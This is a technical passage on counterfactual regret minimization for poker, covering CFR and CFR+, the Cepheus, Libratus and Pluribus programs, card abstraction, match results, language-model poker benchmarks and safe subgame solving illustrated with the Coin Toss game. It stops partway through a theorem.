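Bluffing's benefit to the winning hand affects A's strategy through changes in B's. Because A has stopped bluffing, B calls only a quarter of the time in the fourth iteration and folds to every bet from the fifth to the tenth. Bluffing is now profitable, and its regret climbs from −0.75 to +0.5 by the end of the sixth iteration. A bluffs with 2/3 of her losing hands in the seventh iteration and with all of them from the eighth to the tenth. B's regret for not calling then climbs, and he starts to call again in the eleventh.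 The program changes A's bluffing rate, updates B's strategy against it, and then updates A's strategy against B's new one. It never calculates how B would respond to a different bluffing rate.

Successive decisions in the same hand are also connected more directly. If A could bet again later, the value of her first bet would depend on her current policy for the second. But what she would do with other cards can affect the value of her present action only through the opponent's policy, which changes only between iterations, not while a regret is being calculated.

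The rates in the bluffing game overshoot in both directions because each player responds to what the other has just been doing. The average rates settle even though the policies keep oscillating.

### Why local regrets are enough

The main theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues connects the local regrets to the overall one. A player's average overall regret is at most the sum, over all her information sets, of the largest positive regret there:

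average overall regret ≤ (1/*T*) × [sum over *I* of the largest *R⁺(I, a)*].

If the program reduces every local regret, it also reduces the overall regret, even though switching to another policy may change a player's actions at thousands of information sets at once.

The proof makes the switch one step at a time. Take any deterministic policy *x* and start at the player's first decision. First let her take the action that *x* prescribes there and then return to her current policy. The change in her payoff is the local regret of that one action. Then, at each information set she may come to next, let her switch to *x* there as well, and so on to the end of the game. Morrill (2022), in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, shows that these gains add up exactly:

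gain from *x* starting at *I* = (local regret at *I* of *x*'s action) + [sum over the next information sets *I′* of the gain from *x* starting at *I′*].

Applying this repeatedly turns the overall regret for not playing *x* into a sum of local regrets at the information sets that *x* can reach. The theorem has an inequality because it replaces each local regret with the largest positive regret at that information set and includes the information sets that *x* never reaches.

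The argument uses perfect recall twice. First, perfect recall ensures that the player's own factor is the same at every node of an information set, so a counterfactual value does not depend on her earlier play. Second, it ensures that each later information set can follow only one of her actions at *I*. Otherwise, one local choice might have to continue two different lines of play.

Morrill has an example in which a player chooses twice between the same two actions, gaining 1 if her choices match and losing 1 if they don't. When she makes the second choice, she has forgotten the first. Always taking the first action is a perfect policy, and so is always taking the second. But these policies call for different actions at the second choice, so whatever she does there, her local regrets against them add up to 2 in every round, and at least one of them keeps growing. Minimizing local regrets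 therefore fails, even though the overall problem is trivial and a player who always takes the first action has no overall regret. Some simplified poker games also make players forget part of what they have seen, and Bowling and colleagues describe these games as powerful but unsound. CFR can run on them, but its guarantee no longer applies.

With perfect recall, regret matching gives an explicit rate of convergence. If a player's payoffs span a range Δ, and she has *N* information sets with at most *k* actions each, then

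average overall regret ≤ Δ × *N* × √*k* ÷ √*T*.

Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The bound holds whatever the opponent does, even if he tries to maximize the player's regret, but it is very loose. In the bluffing game, A's payoffs run from −1 to 2 and she has two information sets with two actions each, so the bound is about 8.5 ÷ √*T*. After three iterations that is 4.9, more than the whole range of her payoffs, while her actual regret is 0.125. The bound guarantees a regret of 0.01 only after about 720,000 iterations. Researchers have since tightened it several times, and Burch calculates that his version is at least 26,000 times smaller for limit hold'em than any earlier one.

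### Sampling and the first results

Zinkevich and colleagues tried the algorithm on two-player limit hold'em. The full game was too large, so they used an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar hands. In each round of betting, they sorted hands into ten groups by a measure of their chance of winning that favours hands whose strength is still likely to change. They formed each round's groups within those of the previous round, so the players in the smaller game still forgot nothing. The smaller game had 1.65 × 10^12 game states and 57 million information sets. The largest poker games solved before then had about 10^10 states.

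Going through all the states in every iteration would have been slow, so in each iteration the program drew one sequence of card groups for the two players and updated only the information sets that could occur with it. This reduced an iteration to 18,496 states. The sampled regrets are still right on average. In the first iteration of the bluffing game, for example, B's regret for calling would be −0.25 if the program dealt A the winning hand and +0.5 if it dealt her the losing hand. Each deal comes up half the time, so the average is 0.125, which is the exact figure. Sampling makes each iteration noisier, so the program needs more of them, but in poker the time saved per iteration far outweighs this.

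After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the policy was exploitable for 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. It was already exploitable for less than 13 thousandths after 200 million iterations, when the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. In the full game, the policy won 20 thousandths of a bet per hand against a version with five groups per round instead of ten, and 55 thousandths against PsOpti4, the stronger half of the program that won the 2006 computer poker competition.

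The figure of 2.2 applies only to opponents confined to the same merged hands. Nobody could compute the exploitability of such programs in the full game until a faster method appeared in 2011. Bowling and colleagues give the results for a series of programs from the University of Alberta, where CFR was developed. Hyperborean 2007, which also used a variant of CFR, was exploitable for 298 mbb/h in the full game, about 40% of what a player loses by folding every hand. Hyperborean 2011 was exploitable for 106 mbb/h, but it lost only 8 mbb/h to a near-perfect opponent that played its own equilibrium policy rather than one aimed at Hyperborean's weaknesses.

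Many later implementations also sampled parts of the tree, using techniques that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009. Morrill describes a version called pure CFR, which samples actions as well as cards. It draws a single action for the player at each information set and computes the regrets as if her policy always took that action.

### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

Cepheus, the program that came very close to an equilibrium in the full game, does not sample. It uses CFR+, a variant that Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues list four changes from the usual practice. CFR+ goes through the entire tree in every iteration. It updates the two players in turn, not simultaneously. It weights iteration *t* in proportion to *t* in the average, so early play counts for less. Most importantly, it resets an accumulated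 regret to zero when it becomes negative.

Resetting negative regrets to zero lets the program return sooner to an action that used to be bad. In the basic version of the bluffing game, A's regret for bluffing fell to −0.75 after three iterations. B stopped calling soon afterwards, but A did not bluff again until the seventh iteration, because her regret first had to rise above zero. With the reset as the only change, she bluffs again in the fifth.

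CFR+ has a worst-case bound of the same order as CFR's but is much faster in practice. On random games with 1,000 actions for each player, Tammelin and colleagues needed 510 iterations of CFR and 83 of CFR+ to bring exploitability down to 0.001. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR did not reach it within 10,000. They partly explain the difference by comparing a player with alternatives that may switch actions during the run. Regret matching can do very badly in this comparison, whereas the version with the reset still has a bound that shrinks with time.

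Cepheus ran on 4,800 processors for 68.5 days. After removing hands that differ only in their suits, the game still had 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, and storing the regrets and the policy would have taken 262 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 11 terabytes. Each iteration took an hour on average, and after 1,579 iterations the policy was exploitable for 0.986 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues had set 1 mbb/h as the threshold for calling the game "essentially solved". They imagined someone playing the most damaging policy against the program without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Below the threshold, that player would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

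Cepheus plays the final policy from its CFR+ run, while the theorem covers only the average policy. With CFR+, the current policy often converges as well, though nobody had proved that it must. The researchers also computed an average for part of the run, found it more exploitable, and discarded it. They based their claim to have solved the game on a direct measurement of the final policy's exploitability.

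### Faster variants

Most of the later improvements give early iterations even less weight. Discounted CFR, which Brown and Sandholm published in 2019, shrinks the accumulated regrets in every iteration. After iteration *t*, it multiplies positive regrets by *t*^α ÷ (*t*^α + 1), negative regrets by *t*^β ÷ (*t*^β + 1), and the accumulated average policy by (*t* ÷ (*t* + 1))^γ. They recommend α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. With these settings, each iteration halves the negative regrets, a milder form of the reset in CFR+. Predictive CFR+ uses the values from the last iteration to predict the next ones.

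*Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, AAAI 2026) changes these settings during the run, with γ starting at 30 and falling to 25. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the policy from iteration 500 then has about a hundred-millionth of the weight of the final policy, compared with a quarter when γ is fixed at 2. The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code, whereas an earlier method for adjusting the settings needed 24 hours of training on 200 processor cores.

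Over ten test games, Zhang and colleagues' version of Predictive CFR+ ended with an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower, on average, than the best of four earlier algorithms. Small games account for much of this difference, because in some of them exploitability was still falling exponentially when the run ended. The gains were smaller in large poker games, for which they recommend their version of Discounted CFR instead. The algorithms' worst-case bounds still shrink only with the square root of the number of iterations, and a larger γ makes the bounds worse. The algorithms converge faster on actual games but still produce the same kind of approximate equilibrium.

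### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

The bound on a player's own regret does not depend on the number of players or on whether their interests conflict. But low regret need not lead to equilibrium in other games, because the average gains no longer cancel when one adds up the regrets. Suppose two players each choose left or right. Each gains 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If both choose left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, they each gain 1.5 on average, and neither would have done better with a fixed choice, so neither has any regret. But each player's average policy is to choose each side half the time, and if both followed it independently, either could gain more by always choosing left.

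The pattern of joint play is stable in a weaker sense. If two players choose sides based on a coin flip they can both see, neither would want to ignore the result. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium. When all players minimize regret over whole policies, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed policy before seeing any recommendation, such as the result of the coin flip.

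Morrill evaluates algorithms in general games by whether a learner could have done better, looking back, by changing her play in some specified way. He calls this standard hindsight rationality. He shows that CFR meets it for the class of changes in which the player steers towards one particular information set, takes a chosen action there, and otherwise plays as before. CFR does not meet it for other changes that seem just as natural, such as following the original play up to some decision and then departing from it.

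His example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same item. After choosing, the first player also privately guesses whether her opponent chose rock, and earns a tiny bonus if she is right. When CFR played this game against itself, the amount that players could have gained by such late departures stopped shrinking. This happened because of how CFR weights regrets. To learn what to guess after choosing paper, the first player should count only the iterations in which she chose paper, because the two players' choices are correlated across iterations. But counterfactual regret leaves out her own probability of choosing paper, so iterations in which she would never have chosen it count just as much.

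Morrill proves that putting the player's own probability of reaching a decision back into the regrets fixes the problem for changes to a single decision. But the resulting algorithm no longer minimizes regret over whole policies, and minimizing that regret is what leads to equilibrium in two-player poker. In six-player games like those Pluribus plays, CFR still keeps each player's regret low, but low regret no longer guarantees that the average policies are close to an equilibrium.

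## Blueprint strategies in Libratus and Pluribus

Cepheus solved limit hold'em by going through the entire game repeatedly. No-limit hold'em has 10^161 decision points, too many for any program to go through even once. Before the first hand begins, Libratus and Pluribus instead compute a policy for an abstraction, a much smaller game that resembles the real one. This policy, called the blueprint, roughly covers the whole game. Both programs play directly from it only in the early betting rounds, and compute a finer policy for the later rounds when they reach them.

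### Shrinking the game

Limit hold'em uses the same cards, so nearly all the extra size of the no-limit game comes from the freedom to choose bet sizes. In the version researchers use, the big blind is 100 chips, each player starts every hand with 20,000, and a bet can be any whole number of chips in between. Brown and Sandholm point out that a bet of 101 is hardly different from a bet of 100. An action abstraction therefore keeps only a few sizes at each decision. Most of Libratus's sizes were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, roughly the ones that earlier strong programs had used most.

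Card abstraction merges hands, sometimes without losing any strategic information. Before any shared card appears, the six and two of spades play exactly like the six and two of hearts, and merging such hands reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169. Even after this kind of merging, 55 million combinations of private and shared cards remain in the third betting round and 2.4 billion in the fourth. Libratus's blueprint keeps all the remaining hands separate in the first two rounds, but sorts the 55 million into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. All hands in a bucket get the same policy, and the average bucket holds 22 hands in the third round and 1,920 in the fourth. A king-high flush may share a bucket with a queen-high flush, although Brown and Sandholm admit that this difference can decide who wins at the highest level.

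To play from a blueprint, the program looks up the bucket for its cards and the sequence of bets so far, reads off the probability of each action, and picks one at random. If the opponent has bet an amount that the abstraction leaves out, the program first has to round it to a nearby size. Pluribus does this with a randomized rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Between neighbouring sizes of *A* and *B* times the pot, the rule's midpoint is

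(*A* + *B* + 2*AB*) ÷ (*A* + *B* + 2).

For bets of half the pot and the whole pot, this gives 5/7 of the pot, slightly less than the ordinary midpoint of 3/4. This seems sensible because, in the one-bet bluffing game, the right calling rate against a bet of *S* times the pot is 1/(1 + *S*), which is 2/3 for the smaller bet and 1/2 for the larger. At 5/7 of the pot, the rate is 7/12, halfway between them.

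### Computing the policy by self-play

Both blueprints come from a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimization. In each simulated hand, one player explores by trying every action at each of her decisions and updating her regrets, while chance and the other players take one random action whenever they act. The players take turns exploring. Libratus also counts how often each player picks each action while another player explores, and its blueprint plays each action in proportion to these counts. An average policy must be weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead to a decision. The counts already include this weighting because those choices affect how often simulated hands reach the decision.

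Libratus used roughly 3 million core hours to compute several blueprints, and switched between them according to its seat and how the humans opened. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus as the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player tables. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on a single 64-core server with less than 512 gigabytes of memory, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

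Pluribus's blueprint took so little computation partly because it is much coarser than Libratus's. The *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) report 200 buckets for each round after the first. On average, a bucket therefore covers 6,434 hands in the second round and about 12 million in the last. In each of the last two rounds, the first player to raise can bet only half the pot, the whole pot or all her chips. This still leaves 664,845,654 possible sequences of bets. Self-play reached only 413,507,309 of them, and the program saved memory by allocating space for a sequence only when it first occurred.

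A finished run leaves small probabilities on poor actions because self-play stops before they reach zero. Brown and Sandholm show that deleting every action below some threshold can make the policy easy to exploit, even when the change looks harmless for each hand on its own. Suppose a program just calls on its opening move with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. An opponent who sees this call learns very little. With a threshold of 5%, the program would make the call only with bad hands, and the opponent would know it. Libratus therefore dropped an action only if its probability was below 4% for every hand it could hold.

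### What the buckets forget

In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues used an abstraction that subdivided each round's groups to form the next round's, so a player in the smaller game remembered her earlier groups. With ten groups per round, this produces 10,000 by the fourth round, but they distinguish only ten kinds of current hand for each history. An abstraction that discards the history can use all 10,000 to describe the player's current cards. Libratus's blueprint uses an abstraction of this second kind, as did the other leading programs of the time. The players in its abstraction therefore lack perfect recall, even though players in real poker have it.

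Forgetting undermines the regret calculation, as a small example shows. Suppose a third-round bucket contains two hands. The program always plays the first hand this far but folds the second before any shared card appears. Facing a bet now, calling is worth 1 chip more than folding with the first hand and 2 chips less with the second. Let everybody else's factor in the reach probability be 0.1 for each. The counterfactual value of calling, compared with folding, is then

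0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.1,

so the bucket learns to fold. But the program never gets here with the second hand. Judged from before the deal, its own factor is 1 for the first hand and 0 for the second, and calling is better than folding by

1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 0.1 × (−2) = +0.1.

Here, a hand that the program would never play this far determines how it plays a hand that does get this far. Brown and Sandholm describe the hands in a bucket as fighting over the bucket's policy. This conflict could not arise with perfect recall, because the player's own actions would contribute the same factor to the probability of reaching this point with either hand.

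They reduce the problem by skipping actions with very negative regret during self-play. Pluribus skips most such actions in 95% of iterations. In the example, it would then explore playing on with the second hand only a twentieth as often, so the sum would become 0.1 − 0.01 = +0.09 and the program would learn to call with that bucket. Brown and Sandholm adopted the technique in Libratus partly for speed, and it made self-play about three times as fast. It can't help when the program really does reach the third round with both hands and they need different actions, because whatever the program does with the bucket will be wrong for one of them.

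The usual proof that self-play approaches an equilibrium no longer applies to such an abstraction. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) gives the first guarantees for counterfactual regret minimization with forgetful players, but only for restricted classes of games. Among other conditions, the situations that a player confuses must have closely matching continuations. Brown and Sandholm do not claim that Libratus's buckets meet these conditions. They write that forgetting may prevent the blueprint from converging to an equilibrium, but that the method still finds good policies in practice.

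This also limits how well blueprints serve as examples of policy selection. In poker itself, evaluating a choice when it is made gives the same answer as evaluating it before the deal, as long as the other players' policies stay fixed. In the game the blueprint was made for, the two evaluations can disagree, and the algorithm's local updates are not guaranteed to favour the policy that is better when judged before the deal.

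### Where the blueprint is used, and how Libratus repaired it

Libratus usually plays from its blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where it merges no hands. From the third round on, or earlier if no further bets or raises are possible, it solves the rest of the hand during play without merging hands, using the blueprint only to estimate what each hand is worth. Pluribus plays from its blueprint only in the first round, and even then it computes a new strategy if an opponent's raise differs by more than 100 chips from every size in the abstraction and at most four players are left.

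Brown and Sandholm tested how much the stored policy contributes by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 computer poker competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
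| Solving during play, with only the bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 uses | +59 ± 28 |
| Solving during play, as in the match against humans | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as good as the previous champion, so most of Libratus's advantage came from what it computed during play. Removing unlikely actions seemed to help against an opponent that never adjusts, but Brown and Sandholm warn that doing so makes a policy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They did not use it in the last two betting rounds when Libratus played against humans.

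Libratus's weak point was first-round bets of unusual sizes, which it had to round to sizes in its abstraction. Each evening during the match, for every gap between two neighboring sizes, it added up how far the humans' first-round bets that day had been from the nearer size. It then added a new size in the middle of each of the two gaps with the largest totals, computed a policy for responding to it overnight, and added that policy to the blueprint. The simulated opponent in these calculations could also choose a standard size, because otherwise Libratus would have assumed that the opponent made the new bet with every hand. By the end of the match, Libratus was using policies from these repairs in about half of its hands.

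A riskier version solved for the day's most common bet size without a standard alternative. Libratus used that answer only against a player who had chosen this size the last eight times he bet in the same situation. The humans changed their sizes almost every day, so it rarely applied.

The self-improver used the humans' bets, but not their cards, to choose which parts of the game to work on. Apart from the eight-in-a-row rule, it did not adapt to how these particular people played. Brown and Sandholm avoided exploiting opponents because a policy that targets one player's mistakes usually introduces mistakes of its own.

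### Six players

Self-play need not lead to an equilibrium in six-player poker, and computing one by other means would also be hard. Brown and Sandholm note that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium even in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be made into one by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff brings the total to zero.

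Even if Pluribus had an equilibrium policy, playing it might not be safe. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, every equilibrium spaces them evenly. Suppose each player computes an equilibrium on her own, and the first gets 12-4-8 on a clock face, the second 2-6-10 and the third 10-2-6, with positions listed in player order. The first player then stands at 12, and the other two both stand at 6. Each has followed an equilibrium policy, but together they are not in equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

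The guarantee against losing also disappears with six players. In a two-player game, the program gains whatever its opponent loses by a mistake, but with six players that gain may go to someone else. Several players' choices may also combine to hurt a player who has made no mistake.

With six players, the algorithm is guaranteed only to have low regret and to gradually abandon any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Beyond that, Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that consistently beats strong humans. If Pluribus does so, the minimax theorem can't explain why. Pluribus's blueprint is an average policy, although no theorem favours the average over the current policy with six players. For the later rounds, it averages snapshots of the current policy saved every 200 minutes, which reduced memory use by nearly half compared with keeping a running average.

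### The matches

In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how they did. To reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm put the humans in pairs and dealt each pair mirrored cards, so the cards one player held against Libratus were the ones Libratus held against the other.

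The rules favoured the humans in other ways. Every evening they got a record of the day's hands, including cards that Libratus had folded. They could analyse the hands with any software, bring in outside help, and agree on who would try which bet sizes the next day. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, or about 17,600 big blinds in all, and beat each of the four humans. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent.

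Pluribus played 10,000 hands in each of two formats. In the first, it played for 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players used aliases, so they could track each other's habits without knowing who was who, and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb per game with a standard error of 25. In the second format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about their opponents' identities and could not deliberately collude. The copies won 32 mbb per game with a standard error of 15.

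Both results are significant on the one-sided 95% test that Brown and Sandholm chose, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.014, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. A two-sided 95% interval for the first result runs from about −1 to 97. The humans played 13 more hands than planned in that format, and Brown and Sandholm report that including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. In the second format, Ferguson's loss of 25 was not significant on its own.

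These figures already include a correction for luck, AIVAT, which cut the variance by a factor of about nine. Part of the correction is possible only because Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it could hold. Its score can then reflect how it would have done with the other hands as well as the one it was dealt.

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* says that Pluribus's win rate was lower than Libratus's. The two rates are hard to compare because good six-player policies fold most hands at the start. Brown and Sandholm consider a win rate of 48 very high for six-player poker.

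### What a win rate measures

A win rate measures a program's average gain against particular opponents, not its exploitability, which nobody has computed for either program in the full game. The professionals who faced Libratus searched for weaknesses, with more time and help than most players get. But a best response has to exploit every weakness at once, with the right action for every hand, and no human can work that out. A program's losses to a best response can be much larger than its losses in a match. Hyperborean 2011, for example, lost only a little to a near-perfect opponent but would have lost far more to a best response.

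Libratus changed its blueprint overnight and solved most of the later play in each hand afresh, so the 147 mbb/h also doesn't measure one fixed policy. Pluribus's policy did not adapt to its opponents. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans found no weakness they could exploit. But with a standard error of 25 mbb/h, a modest weakness could easily have gone undetected.

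### Whether solvers are still the strongest players

The best recent evidence comes from a company that sells poker training. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and computes its policy during play instead of storing one in advance. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, a blueprint program that had won the last computer poker competition in 2018, by 194 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues conclude that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest no-limit program. They report no match against Libratus or Pluribus, so their claim relies on Slumbot as a common point of comparison.

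They also had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against it, and all lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/h, compared with 1,362 for GPT-4. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) narrowed the gap by giving models a library of rules that expert players had written. GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/h with these rules and 132 without them. That is better than Slumbot's result, although Slumbot faced the 2022 version of the program. The rules also depend partly on solvers, because they include tables of how often to play each starting hand, which the experts based on their knowledge of equilibrium play. As of May 2026, solvers were still ahead of every language model in these tests, but by much less than three years earlier.

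Provost and colleagues think that language models choose the most profitable action for each hand without considering what else they might hold. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raises before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it does. Computing a whole policy should prevent this kind of mistake. But GTO Wizard AI plays a fixed approximation of an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponents. Playing good actions with the wrong frequencies therefore loses almost nothing against it, just as A's bluffing rate made no difference in the bluffing game while B called half the time. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark detects only actions that lose money outright. The models' losses show that they often choose bad actions, but do not measure how much they would lose by choosing hand by hand against an opponent who noticed.

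## Subgame solving: revising part of the policy during play

Most of Libratus's advantage over the previous champion program came from subgame solving, which replaces part of the blueprint during play with a more detailed policy for the current situation. Chess programs do something similar when they search forward from the position on the board and ignore how the game might otherwise have gone. Ignoring those alternatives can fail in poker, because the right policy for one part of the game may depend on payoffs in another part that the players never reached.

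Poker subgames are also larger than chess subgames. A chess subgame is one position and everything that can follow from it. A poker subgame can't start from a single node, because a player has to make the same choice at all the nodes she can't tell apart. Burch illustrates this with Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. A player with the jack doesn't know whether she faces the queen or the king, so both deals belong to the same subgame. An opponent with the queen doesn't know whether he faces the jack or the king, which brings in another deal, and so on until the subgame includes all six. Only public events, such as a bet or a shared card, split the game into separate subgames.

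### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm use a small game, Coin Toss, to show how one part of a game depends on another. Sam tosses a fair coin and only he sees the result. He can sell the coin or play. If he plays, Ruth guesses how the coin landed. The table shows Sam's gain, which is Ruth's loss.

| Coin | Sam sells | Sam plays, Ruth guesses Heads | Sam plays, Ruth guesses Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |
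| Tails | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |

Ruth may also forfeit, which gives Sam 1 whatever the coin shows. She should never do this, but it matters below.

If Ruth guesses Heads with probability *q* and Tails otherwise, playing is worth 1 − 2*q* to Sam when he has Heads and 2*q* − 1 when he has Tails. At *q* = 1/4, these amounts are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as he would get by selling, so he averages 0 whatever he does. Ruth can't push his average below 0, because he can average 0 by always selling. If she uses any other *q*, his best reply earns him, on average, the distance between *q* and 1/4. That is 0.75 if she always guesses Heads and 0.25 if she always guesses Tails.

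If the two selling prices are swapped, so that Sam loses 0.5 by selling Heads and gains 0.5 by selling Tails, Ruth should guess Heads with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. She still guesses only after Sam has decided to play, and the payoffs for guessing are the same. Only the amount he would have received for selling has changed. A program that looked only at the subgame after "play" therefore couldn't determine which probability was right.

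### Solving against the blueprint's beliefs

Brown and Sandholm then give the players a deliberately poor blueprint for the original prices. Sam plays three quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. Ruth guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits a quarter of the time. Against her policy, Sam expects to earn 0 by playing with Heads and 0.5 by playing with Tails. His best reply is to sell Heads and play Tails, which earns him 0.5 on average, so her blueprint is exploitable for 0.5.

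The most obvious way to improve her guess is to infer the state of the coin from Sam's decision to play. According to the blueprint, he holds Heads and plays with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and holds Tails and plays with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance of Heads after he plays is therefore

0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.25) = 3/5.

Guessing Heads is then right three times in five, so Ruth always guesses Heads. But Sam can respond by selling every Heads coin and playing every Tails coin, which earns him 0.75, so Ruth's revised policy is worse than the blueprint.

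Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving. It assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, computes the resulting probabilities for the hidden cards, and uses them to solve the rest of the game. A safe method guarantees that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

### Capping what the opponent can gain

Burch and two colleagues published the first safe method, re-solving, in 2014. It adds a choice for Sam at the start of the subgame. After seeing the coin, he can enter the subgame or opt out. If he opts out, he receives what his best reply to Ruth's blueprint would earn him in the subgame, which is 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails. Each side of the coin has a starting probability of 1/2, because the starting probabilities leave out Sam's earlier choices. The program solves this augmented subgame and keeps Ruth's part of the solution.

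Ruth can always hold Sam to his opt-out payments by playing the blueprint, so any solution must do at least as well for Ruth on each side of the coin. This makes the method safe. Burch explains that the subgame's contribution to Sam's total is the sum, over his private situations, of his own probability of reaching each one times his counterfactual value there. Ruth can affect only the values, because Sam controls the probabilities. If none of the values rises, the total cannot rise, however he decides which coins to play.

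In Coin Toss, the caps require 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0 and 2*q* − 1 ≤ 0.5. Ruth may therefore guess Heads with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4, conceding between 0.25 and 0.5. Re-solving can return any of these policies, even the blueprint with its forfeits. It was originally meant to save memory. A program could discard its policy for a subgame, store only the opponent's values, and compute an equally good policy when needed.

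Maxmargin solving, which Moravčík and colleagues published in 2016, makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The margin for each of Sam's private situations is the amount by which the new policy lowers his value below its cap. It is 2*q* − 1 with Heads and 1.5 − 2*q* with Tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *q* = 5/8, where both are 0.25. Ruth now concedes 0.375, less than with the blueprint but far more than necessary.

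Maxmargin puts weight on lowering Sam's value for playing Heads, although he already does better by selling. Reach subgame solving takes this into account. If Sam plays Heads against Ruth's blueprint, he gets 0 instead of the 0.5 he would get by selling, and Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. Ruth can let the value of playing Heads rise by up to 0.5 without giving him a reason to play it, so the reach method raises his opt-out payment for Heads from 0 to 0.5. The payment for Tails stays at 0.5, because playing Tails was not a mistake.

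The new caps allow any *q* from 1/4 to 3/4. This range includes the best policy, which concedes nothing, but re-solving with these caps doesn't guarantee choosing it. (Brown and Sandholm's text swaps the best probabilities here.) Combining the reach method with maxmargin sets 2*q* − 0.5 equal to 1.5 − 2*q*, so Ruth guesses each side half the time and concedes 0.25.

| Method | Probability of guessing Heads | Ruth concedes |
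|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with forfeits | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach with re-solving | 1/4 to 3/4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Reach with maxmargin | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Best possible | 1/4 | 0 |

The ranges for the re-solving methods assume that Ruth never forfeits.

In poker, the gifts mostly concern hands that an opponent should have folded. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus paper gives the example of a seven and a deuce of different suits, the worst starting hand. Earlier safe methods would not let this hand's value rise at all in a later round, even though a sensible opponent would never still be holding it. The reach method lets the value rise a little, so the program can defend better against hands the opponent is likely to hold.

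### Revising every subgame at once

A program solves only the subgame that comes up, but it would have solved any other in the same way. Brown and Sandholm point out that its policy is therefore the same as if it had solved every subgame separately before the game began. Any guarantee has to hold for this whole policy, not only for the subgame the program solves.

This limits how the program can use gifts. Suppose that, after Sam plays, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing games. In both, Ruth's blueprint guesses Heads half the time, so playing Heads is worth 0 to Sam, while selling is worth 0.5. If Ruth revised only the first game, she could always guess Tails there. Playing Heads would then be worth 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5, which is no more than selling. But if she did the same in the second game, playing Heads would be worth 1, more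 than selling. So she has to divide the gift between the games, for example by letting the value of Heads rise by at most 0.5 in each.

Solving other subgames can also shrink a gift. If selling leads to further play and Ruth revises her policy there too, selling Heads might be worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. For their strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on the gift. In their experiments, this bound counts only alternatives that would have ended the game immediately, such as folding, because no later revision can change their value.

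Their theorem then applies to any private situation *I* in which a best-responding opponent would enter the subgame:

exploitability after revising the subgame ≤ exploitability before revising it − *w(I)* × margin at *I*,

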